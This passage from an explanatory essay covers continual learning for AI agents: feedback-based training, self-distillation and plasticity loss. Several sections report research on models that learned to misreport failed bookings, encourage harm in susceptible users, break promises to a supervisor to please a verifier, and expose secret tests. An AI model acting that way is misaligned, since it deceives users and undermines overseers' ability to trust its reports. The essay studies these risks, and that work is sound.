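This falls below 0.85 when q(1 + k) is above 0.5. If the audit only cancels the point, it has to cover more than half of the approved work. If it covers 5%, it also has to impose a penalty of more than nine points. Small audits can therefore work only if the penalty is much larger than the ordinary reward.

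The owner could instead give partial credit for admitting a failure. The candid agent scores higher if each admission earns more than a third of a point. But an agent could then earn that credit by giving up on hard invoices, much as Cursor's Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits.

### Training on simulated users

Six months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

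In one setting, the user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool and tends to give a thumbs-down when told about the error. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, to avoid the subject, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking about the weather in New York. In another setting, where users discussed personal problems, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in people who wanted approval for it.

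Most people would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users were susceptible and the rest gave sensible feedback. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups using clues in the users' backgrounds, even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

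This makes the harm easy to miss. A tester who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of reading none from the 2%. Average scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not change. An agent that worked for fifty managers might similarly learn to hide its failures from the one who never checks its work and be candid with the rest.

Williams and colleagues tested two defenses, with mixed results. They added ordinary safety examples to the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to stop the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but the booking model stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from booking at all.

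The experiment involved no real users, its conversations lasted one or two turns, and its largest model had 27 billion weights, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. It shows that flawed feedback can teach targeted deception, but not how often this happens in a commercial product with better-trained models and many rewards. Around the same time, Wen and colleagues published a study with real people that found a milder version of the problem. Training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers.

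### Siding with the verifier

Later work on much stronger models studies what goals RL teaches them. Two models can do equally good work, one because the developer wants it and the other because the verifier rewards it. Nobody can distinguish the two by their behavior as long as the verifier rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that OpenAI's verifier rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the verifier and the leaders swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise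 and completing the task.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the verifier rewards completion | Believes the verifier rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it believed the verifier wanted honesty, so it could have scored very well on an ordinary honesty test. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also increasingly followed what they believed the verifier preferred on details such as single or double quotation marks. When other authorities conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' choices changed little. The trend toward following the verifier was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

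These were unfinished versions of an older model, and the effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 by comparing versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for the habit to develop, or o3's training may have been unusual in some other way.

Researchers have begun to work out why traits like this spread. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form it is

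change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z measures the trait, w is how strongly each variant is selected, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. Suppose half of a model's attempts follow the candid pattern and half the concealing one, and each round of training multiplies them in proportion to their approval. The covariance is 0.0125 and the average approval is 0.875, so the concealing share rises by about 1.4 percentage points, to 51.4%. After 40 rounds it is about 91%.

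Concealment spreads here because it directly raises approval, but a trait can also spread without doing so. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simple simulation in which a hidden quality determines the reward and a second trait tends to accompany that quality. The second trait became more common even though it didn't affect the reward. For example, if long, confident reports happen to accompany good bookkeeping, training may make all reports long and confident. But a trait can't spread if it appears in none of the model's attempts, so the model's behavior before this training matters.

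This complicates the case for training environments. Variety discourages tricks that work in only one environment, but working out what the verifier rewards helps in all of them. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that more variety will remove reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model that shares its developer's aims.

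### Built environments can be inspected

The o3 results came from training with automatic scoring, which suggests that training in built environments is risky too, not just training on user feedback. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because a note in its input revealed that the verifier favored even numbers. They also cite METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its early submissions to expose a task's secret tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four environments with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

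A developer can do more about such tricks in a built environment, without exposing real customers to the model's mistakes. It can read and correct the verifier's code, then rescore all the old attempts to find which ones earned points unfairly. It can restart training from a version that never learned the trick. It can also insert failures on purpose and check whether the model reports them.

The verifier also has access to the answers. In the invoice example, a verifier that compares the agent's entries with the correct ledger detects every failure, so the candid agent correctly scores 85% and the concealing one 80%. But if the verifier is a second model that reads only the agent's summary, the concealing agent may again score higher. A firm that writes its own scoring rules for reinforcement fine-tuning must also choose between checking the agent's work and checking only its summary.

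Environments are less likely to catch problems that their designers never thought of. OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery, and real users exposed it within days. A traveler who arrives to find no booking will complain, even if she gave the agent a thumbs-up when it lied about making one. Cursor already turns such complaints into tests and training tasks. If developers used feedback only for this purpose and took the training reward from somewhere else, they would avoid much of the danger, though they would learn more slowly from each customer.

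### Testing a model that keeps changing

OpenAI released one new model to everyone, and it stayed the same while people worked out what was wrong with it. A model that learns at work differs from the one its developer tested. A careful safety review would take far longer than Cursor's five-hour cycle. Separate weights for each customer make review harder still, because a problem at one firm may not exist anywhere else.

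In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Dario Amodei said that fixed weights have made alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) easier. Millions of copies meet different situations, but he said it is as if they were all one person. He said that learning after release would introduce new alignment problems. He doubted that AI needs such learning and suggested that going without it might be one way to keep AI safe. He thought an international agreement to avoid it was at least conceivable, though he was skeptical of such treaties.

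How much society would lose by keeping weights fixed depends on whether a long context window can replace most learning on the job, which Amodei and Patel dispute. If it can, the loss would be small. If Patel is right that it can't, the ban would leave much of office work to people, and companies would have a strong reason to break it. An agreement would also have to specify whether the ban covers Cursor's frequent updates.

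An agent's behavior can change even when its weights don't. If it writes in its notes that the owner dislikes bad news, it may start to hide bad news. OpenAI saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally does this. The owner can read the notes and delete a bad one, while a habit in the weights is much harder to find.

After the incident, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. These measures suit a company that releases a model every few weeks or months. If a model changed several times a day, software would have to run most of the tests, and people could examine only a sample.

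Other defenses change the training. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions allow the model to use a trick that the verifier would reward, so that using it doesn't teach the model to disobey. Højmark and colleagues report that this helps only partly. OpenAI has also used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in areas the training didn't cover, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

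Reward-seeking may be manageable for now. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models that care only about their score are more likely than models that secretly pursue long-term goals, but also easier to defend against. Copies of such a model generally don't share a goal, and many would be satisfied with little. The paper also predicts that the danger will become enormous if such models grow far more capable than people.

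A developer can also keep old versions and go back to one, as OpenAI did. OpenAI lost little by doing so because GPT-4o had not been learning each user's job. If the building firm's model learns from the owner's approvals for six months but starts hiding mistakes in the second month, restoring the last version from before then also erases four months of lessons about suppliers and customers. The firm would have to reteach those lessons from its records, after working out which approvals the model had deserved.

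## Self-distillation: moving a session's lessons into the weights

Rewarding a model for its owner's approval teaches it what pleases him, but his corrections can also teach it how to do the work, at least until the session ends. On-policy self-distillation aims to make those lessons last by training them into the weights, and it needs no score. Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, sees it as a way to learn as much as possible from scarce experience on the job.

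### One model in two roles

The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher has the session in its context window, while the student has only the next task. Training has three steps:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. Software runs the teacher over that answer. At each point, the teacher gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

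"On-policy" means the student trains on text it generated itself, including its mistakes. The teacher generates no text, so the second step adds little time.

Suppose P is the student's set of probabilities for the next token and Q is the teacher's. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum covers every possible next token v. Training minimizes the total gap over a whole answer, averaged over the answers the student writes:

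L = average of Σ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ)

Here t counts the tokens in the answer. Suppose the student is dealing with an invoice from the supplier who bills twice, and has written "The next step is to". To keep the example small, assume that only two words can follow, "pay" and "check". The student gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The teacher, which has the owner's warning in its context, gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is

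0.8 × ln (0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36

If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.15. At most other points, such as the spelling of the supplier's name, the student and teacher already agree, so the divergence is close to zero. Training therefore acts mainly on the word where the owner's warning makes a difference.

A simpler way to learn from a session is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the transcript. Patel objects that people don't get better at a job by memorizing everything that happened each day. Fine-tuning on a transcript of the bookkeeper's week would teach the model to reproduce all the greetings, invoice numbers and mistakes in it. Self-distillation uses the transcript only to inform the teacher.

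RL with a single score has a different weakness. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) points out that the score doesn't show where in the answer the mistake was. In the earlier example of four attempts at a duplicate invoice, the two half-right attempts had no effect on training. A teacher that knew the firm had already paid the bill could have identified the wrong step in each.

The method works less well after an early mistake. If the student wrongly writes "pay", the rest of its answer will describe a payment it should never have made, and the teacher's feedback on that wording is of little use. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward.

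A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher has inferred from its context. Yen and colleagues found that many leading models are poor at inferring a person's taste from long records. If a model can't infer from six months of replies which payments worry the owner, self-distillation can't put that knowledge into its weights. Amodei's route and self-distillation both depend on models getting better at learning in context.

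### Learning from examples and complaints

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) tested the method with expert answers instead of a session. For each training question, only the teacher saw an expert's answer. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the new skills were chemistry, calling software tools and medical reasoning. The table gives the model's score on each new skill, with its average on six tests of older abilities in brackets.

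| New skill | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 (65.5) | 66.2 (53.4) | 70.2 (64.5) |
| Tool use | 42.9 (65.5) | 63.2 (56.0) | 70.6 (65.4) |
| Medicine | 30.1 (65.5) | 35.5 (60.2) | 40.2 (65.4) |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than supervised fine-tuning did and preserved nearly all of the model's earlier average score. But after the chemistry training, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, which would matter to an owner who gives a lot of instructions. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell to 35.3.

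The researchers also taught one model the three skills in turn. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it started to lose each skill as soon as training on the next one began.

Another test used facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on the natural disasters of 2025, which could not have been in the model's original training data. The self-distilled model got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the self-distilled model scored 98% and the fine-tuned model scored 80%. This is good evidence that the self-distilled model had learned the facts and could use them in new ways.

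But an untrained model with the right article in its context window scored 91% and 100% on the same two kinds of question. The researchers always supplied the right article, which a real search would sometimes miss. Training also took much more than one reading of the articles. It used questions and answers that GPT-5 wrote about them, which were about five times as long as the articles. When the teacher saw the article but no worked answer, accuracy on the direct questions fell from 89% to 75%. The building firm would do better to keep its suppliers' prices in a file than to train them into the model.

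In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher feedback on the student's attempt. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, then objects that the list should not include n. With that complaint in its context, Qwen3-8B lowered the probability of the part of its code that included n, without having seen a correct version. An owner who says "no, we've already paid that one" is giving the same kind of feedback.

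The main test used 131 programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Self-distillation raised the model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO, the RL method that compares several attempts by their scores, reached 41.2%. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When the only feedback was a score, self-distillation showed the teacher one of the student's successful attempts, and it again did better than GRPO on average. In biology, however, GRPO was ahead on both models tested after five hours of training.

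Hübotter and colleagues also gave the model a single programming problem that it almost never solved, and updated its weights after each failed attempt instead of adding the failure to a growing conversation. It found solutions with about a third as many attempts as a model that just kept trying or one that kept its failures in the conversation. This experiment is closer to one employer's work than the others are, because the model learned from a few failures at one task. But it measured only how soon the model solved that problem, so it doesn't show whether the model would do similar problems better a month later.

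Both methods worked better with larger models. In chemistry, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. This is probably because larger models learn more from their context and so make better teachers. The strongest models of 2026 might therefore gain more than these experiments suggest, though they also have more abilities to lose.

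### A teacher that has no reason to hesitate

Giving the teacher extra information can also make the student perform worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models that reason at length before they answer. The teacher saw full solutions to the math problems used in training. After training, all five models did worse on competition problems. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while another model lost less than one point.

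A model working through a hard problem often writes "wait" or "maybe" and then tries another approach. A teacher with the solution in its context doesn't need to do this, so it gives those words a low probability. The student learns to write them less often, although it doesn't have the solution and still needs to check its work. When they had to answer briefly, the trained models did about as well as before or better, but they lost much of the benefit of thinking for longer.

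Two comparisons support this explanation. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. The smallest student's score rose to 39.2% when its teacher was a larger model without the solution, but fell to 35.0% when that larger model had the solution.

The effect depends on the task. Shenfeld and colleagues raised a reasoning model's medical score from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers became only slightly shorter. But the risk is serious for office work. If the teacher has already looked up the supplier's earlier invoice during the session, it can reject the duplicate at once, and the student may learn to reject that supplier's invoices without looking anything up. The firm would then stop paying some bills it owes.

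Other recent papers also question how well the method protects old abilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies Hübotter and colleagues' method, separating the effect of training on the student's own text from that of imitating the teacher. It found that the method sped up learning of the new subject but did not prevent forgetting and could make the model collapse on unfamiliar tasks. Hübotter and colleagues had themselves measured a small loss on other tests, where the average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4.

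*iSDFT* (2026) attributes part of the problem to treating the teacher's prediction as the complete answer. It proposes moving the student only part of the way toward that prediction. In the "pay" and "check" example, the student might aim for 60% "check" instead of 90%. This would protect more of what the model already knows, but the owner might have to repeat himself.

### Why new lessons erase old ones

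An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *RL's Razor*, helps explain why these methods differ. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained small models on new tasks with either RL or supervised fine-tuning. Even when both reached the same score on the new task, RL preserved old abilities much better. The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's behavior changed on the new task, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models. Larger changes went with more forgetting, and this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a simple experiment and 71% in language models.

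A simple experiment shows why RL changes behavior less than supervised fine-tuning does. A small network had to classify pictures of handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any even digit for even and any odd digit for odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. RL rewards whichever correct answers the network already tends to give, so it changes them little. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to give the answer in the training data, which may be one it would rarely have given before.

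When the researchers picked the correct answers closest to what the network already tended to produce, it forgot even less after supervised fine-tuning than after RL. So forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's behavior, not on the method. Training on the building firm's old payment reminders could therefore cause forgetting. There are many good ways to word a reminder, and training a model to copy the previous clerk's wording changes its behavior without making it any better at collecting money.

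Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also found that RL changed few of their models' weights only because of rounding. The models stored each weight with limited precision, so many tiny changes rounded to zero. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the model and worked equally well. This corrects Patel's argument that RL changes very few weights because it concentrates on what matters for the result. Patel's broader point still holds, since RL did change the model's behavior less.

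A different approach is to limit which weights can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of a small model with a bank of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the 500 slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. They measured this with 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot's score was its share of the new fact's memory use, multiplied by

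ln [1,001 / (n + 1)]

where n is the number of batches that used the slot. If all 1,000 batches used it, the second factor is zero and the slot stays as it was. If only four did, the factor is about 5.3.

The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a different set of questions fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with low-rank adaptation, and by only 11% with the selected slots. The 71% drop suggests a risk for companies that plan to give each customer a small set of extra weights, although the model had only 1.3 billion weights and the training did nothing else to protect its old knowledge. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory slots to already trained models and also finds little forgetting.

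These experiments taught facts, and it is less clear that skills can be stored in separate slots. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, argue that models generalize because they reuse the same internal features in many contexts. The more narrowly a developer confines each lesson, the less it can draw on those shared features or improve them. They conclude that learning gets harder the more a model already knows, and expect thousands of specialized models instead of one that learns everything. Their company, Baseten, sells infrastructure for running specialized models, so it would benefit if they were right.

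Long sequences of updates may be harder than any of these papers suggest. According to 张's report on the September 2026 podcast, Charlie O'Neill's warning about hundreds of small updates applies to on-policy distillation as well as supervised fine-tuning. He said RL preserves general abilities better, but changes the model too little to add much new knowledge. O'Neill gave no measurements, but he trains models for a living. His team's *Write small, learn forever* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stream of tiny updates, but now opens with a warning that this may not be the right approach.

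If the building firm's model learned something every working day, it would go through about 250 updates in a year, and we can't tell from the three-skill experiment what would happen to it. The firm could avoid a long chain of updates by returning to the original model each time and training it on all the saved lessons, but each round would take more compute than the last. Beren Millidge said on the same podcast that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep starting again with new base models.

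### Dreaming

Self-distillation also needs tasks for the student to attempt, and a week at the building firm may include one duplicate invoice or none. Patel has a more speculative idea for generating practice, which he calls dreaming. After a session, the agent would use a large amount of computing to build a simulation of the user's workplace, then try different strategies in it and train its weights on whatever worked. This would combine the two routes to automating work, because the agent would train in an artificial environment, as Mechanize recommends, but would build it itself from what it had seen on the job.

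Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system built a couple of years after DeepMind's AlphaZero. He says that if EfficientZero and a person each had two hours to play an unfamiliar Atari game, EfficientZero would probably win. It needs so little real experience only because it simulates dozens of steps for each step it plays in the real game.

In the same way, the building firm's agent could generate a thousand made-up versions of the December books overnight, each with the firm's real suppliers and accounts and a few hidden duplicate invoices. A single warning from the owner would give the agent thousands of cases to practice on.

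But a simulation can contain only what the agent already believes about the firm. If it thinks the owner wants to approve payments above $10,000, when he said $1,000, it will repeatedly practice the wrong rule. An Atari player finds out within seconds when the game doesn't behave as predicted, but the agent may not find out about its mistake until the owner notices a missing request for approval, which could take until the end of the quarter. Patel acknowledges that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game.

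The agent would also have to write the verifier. Kyle Corbitt has trouble finding people who can write good verifiers, and an agent that sets and grades its own practice could easily reward its own mistakes. It would be safer to let the agent invent the invoices but have ordinary software check the results, since a program can detect whether the agent paid a bill twice. No such program could score a simulated phone call to an angry customer.

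Corbitt's training runs each cost at least a few dozen dollars. At $40 a night for 250 working days, the firm would spend $10,000 a year on dreaming, about a fifth of a bookkeeper's median pay. It would make more sense for the model to dream only after the owner had corrected something important.

### A week of work and a thumbs-up

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent will work alongside someone for a week and then get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the model would absorb what it learned that week through self-distillation, dreaming or some newer method. It would improve with each round, from that user's sessions and everyone else's.

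A thumbs-up for a whole week is weak evidence about any one decision. If the owner overlooks five wrong entries, they remain in the record as if he had accepted them. A teacher with that record in its context may imitate them, and the student will learn to do the same. Shenfeld and colleagues used only expert answers and leave learning from flawed examples and ordinary conversations to future work. The owner could have his accountant check the week's entries before the model learns from them, but he would then be paying for much of the accountant's time.

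The building firm also has much less experience to learn from. It may get a dozen duplicate invoices a year, whereas the medical training used about 20,000 examples. O'Neill and Partridge point out that an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it for as long as she works there. They think continual learning is essentially solved for narrow tasks with plenty of data, such as summarizing documents, and that the hard part is learning and retaining an instruction given only once.

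Companies are nevertheless starting to use the method where they have more data, as Keeta does for customer service. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from Applied Compute, which trains models for businesses, said some customers were starting to update a model while it was serving users. Applied Compute's teachers get hints that the student doesn't see. These businesses can spread the cost over many conversations, which the building firm can't do.

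Self-distillation itself takes fairly little computing. Shenfeld and colleagues needed about 2.5 times the computing of supervised fine-tuning, and four times as long. Running the resulting model may cost more than training it. A chip normally loads a model's weights once and uses them to answer many customers at the same time. If the building firm has its own weights, the chip has to load them for that firm alone. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that this could make computing more than a hundred times less efficient for an individual user than for a large company.

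A small set of extra weights on top of a shared model would avoid most of that cost, as would Cartridges, a method that O'Neill and Partridge describe. Cartridges has the model study a collection of documents and trains a compact version of the cache the model would need to read them, without changing the weights. The firm would load its own small cache into the shared model, which would also be cheaper than keeping six months of records in the context window.

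Writing a note still takes less work than changing the weights, so changing the weights makes most sense for judgment that the owner can't put into words. None of these experiments followed a model through months of work for one employer to see whether its judgment kept improving without the model also learning its own mistakes.

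## Oak Lab: agents that never stop learning

Self-distillation adds lessons to a model that its developer has already trained and frozen. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, wants agents that never stop learning. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* describes their goal as an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

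In his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel summed up Sutton's view as being that an agent would need no special training phase because it would learn on the fly, as animals do. Javed is less strict. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that developers can pretrain a model as much as they like, and that he objects only if it stops learning when he starts to use it. Sutton also expects people to copy experienced agents and let each copy keep learning. The building firm might therefore start with a copy of an agent that had kept another firm's books, which would give it a head start much as training would.

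### Learning from what happens

Sutton objects that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen if they act. He thinks imitation gives them no goal in the world, so they can't tell while working whether an action was right. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, propose agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, with rewards that come from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

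Such results often arrive late. Sutton's remedy is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. If V is that prediction and r is the reward received at this step, then in simplified form the agent learns from

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Suppose a customer's payment is worth 1, and the bookkeeping agent estimates a 40% chance that he will pay. It phones him, he promises to pay by a certain date, and the estimate rises to 70%. No money has arrived, but δ is 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the call earns credit immediately. If he never pays, the estimate falls to zero, and a δ of −0.7 teaches the agent to give such promises less weight. The agent can therefore learn before the money arrives, but a threatening phone call might earn credit too.

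Patel asked whether rewards could carry enough information for an agent to learn everything a new employee picks up. Sutton replied that an agent also learns from everything else it observes, by building a model of what follows from its actions. This partly answers Toby Ord's objection that RL provides very little information per attempt. An agent can still learn how customers react from a phone call that earns no reward.

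### A world too big to simulate

When Patel asked how people become useful at work, Sutton answered with what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can store a perfect account of the world, so each has to rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. People therefore become useful at work by learning their own part of it.

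An agent with limited memory may have to keep learning even if the world follows a fixed pattern. Suppose customers take 60 days to pay during one half of the year and 20 days during the other, and an agent can store only one number for the expected delay. If it settles on 40, it is always wrong by 20 days. If it moves its estimate halfway toward the latest figure each month, it is badly wrong when the delay changes but soon recovers, and its average error is about 13 days.

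But an agent that can store two numbers and read a calendar does better than either, without any further learning. A language model could also write "slow in summer" in its notes. The hypothesis gives a good reason for something to change after release, but it doesn't show that the weights must. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context. To argue for changing the weights, he gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet. To be comparable, a change at the building firm would have to overturn something basic about how the agent works, and a new supplier doesn't do that.

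*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) shows how far ordinary training environments are from what Sutton has in mind. It proposes that in a suitable simulator, adding capacity to an agent should always help, and the best agent of any fixed size should never stop learning. A simulated accounting office fails both tests once a model has mastered it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) addresses this problem by making the agent part of the simulated world, which then always has more capacity than the agent.

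Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake", because any program that generates it simulates a tiny world. His example was that he cared what the investors interviewing him were thinking, which he could not learn from a simulator. Javed added that human experts have to decide what to simulate. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, specialists would first have to work out what practice it needed.

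One interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers must have repeatedly fixed those simulators after comparing them with real roads, and asked why the agent couldn't do this itself. He favors having the agent learn a simulator from its own experience and correct it when it proves wrong, an approach close to Patel's idea of dreaming.

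These arguments, like Patel's point about work that nobody can replay, are stronger against coverage than against generalization. The cars also show that an imperfect simulator can be worth a lot of human labor when many customers share the result.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent that learns throughout its life needs a network that stays able to learn. Standard networks can lose this ability, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting because a network may still perform well on old tasks but be slow to learn a new one.

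*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, to demonstrate the problem. A network was given a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, it went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The 1,000 kinds of picture allow about half a million pairs. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score means that the network is learning less well.

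On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a simple linear model, and with some settings it did worse. Many of the network's units had become almost inactive or duplicated one another. A network starts with random weights, so its units behave in varied ways that training can build on. Long training had removed much of this variety.

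Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds some randomness back. Alongside ordinary training, it does three things:

1. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes, by multiplying the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At intervals, it picks the unit with the lowest score, leaving out units that are too new to have proved useful.
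3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit affects nothing until training finds a use for it.

In another experiment, a network had to recognize five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. By the end, a network trained the ordinary way was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 kinds. Continual backpropagation, which replaced about one of a layer's 512 units every 200 updates, removed the loss. A simulated four-legged robot failed more drastically. With a standard RL method, it improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it kept improving.

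Continual backpropagation did best on the ImageNet tasks, but an older technique that penalizes large weights also kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. This weakens the study's broader claim that lasting plasticity requires a random element. In the robot experiment, however, the penalty alone made the weights too small for the robot to settle on good behavior.

### How far this applies to language models

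Those networks were small and learned from pictures or simulated movement. The best test on language so far comes from the AI company Zyphra. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models were trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it improved.

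At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after practicing other languages. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The smallest two declined right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights held out until after the seventh. Three small models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. For a model with P weights, the researchers estimated that the decline begins after T blocks of 5 billion tokens, where

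T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

This gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, and would give about 540 trillion for Oak Lab's trillion weights. At 30,000 tokens a day, every day of the year, our bookkeeper would need about 49 million years to produce that much. The formula is unreliable at a size 3,000 times larger than any model tested, and training repeatedly on a few of one firm's records may do damage sooner than training on fresh text. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that a large model would stop learning during a few years at one employer, and forgetting looks like the more urgent problem.

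Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a model with a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard tests. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Part of the smaller model's drop was due to forgetting. Longer pretraining had made its weights more fragile, so later training destroyed more of what the model knew.

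The kind of training matters too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When RL Fails after SFT* that too much supervised fine-tuning left models less able to improve through RL. But *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large pretrained robot-control models learned a series of tasks through RL with little forgetting, using only low-rank adaptation.

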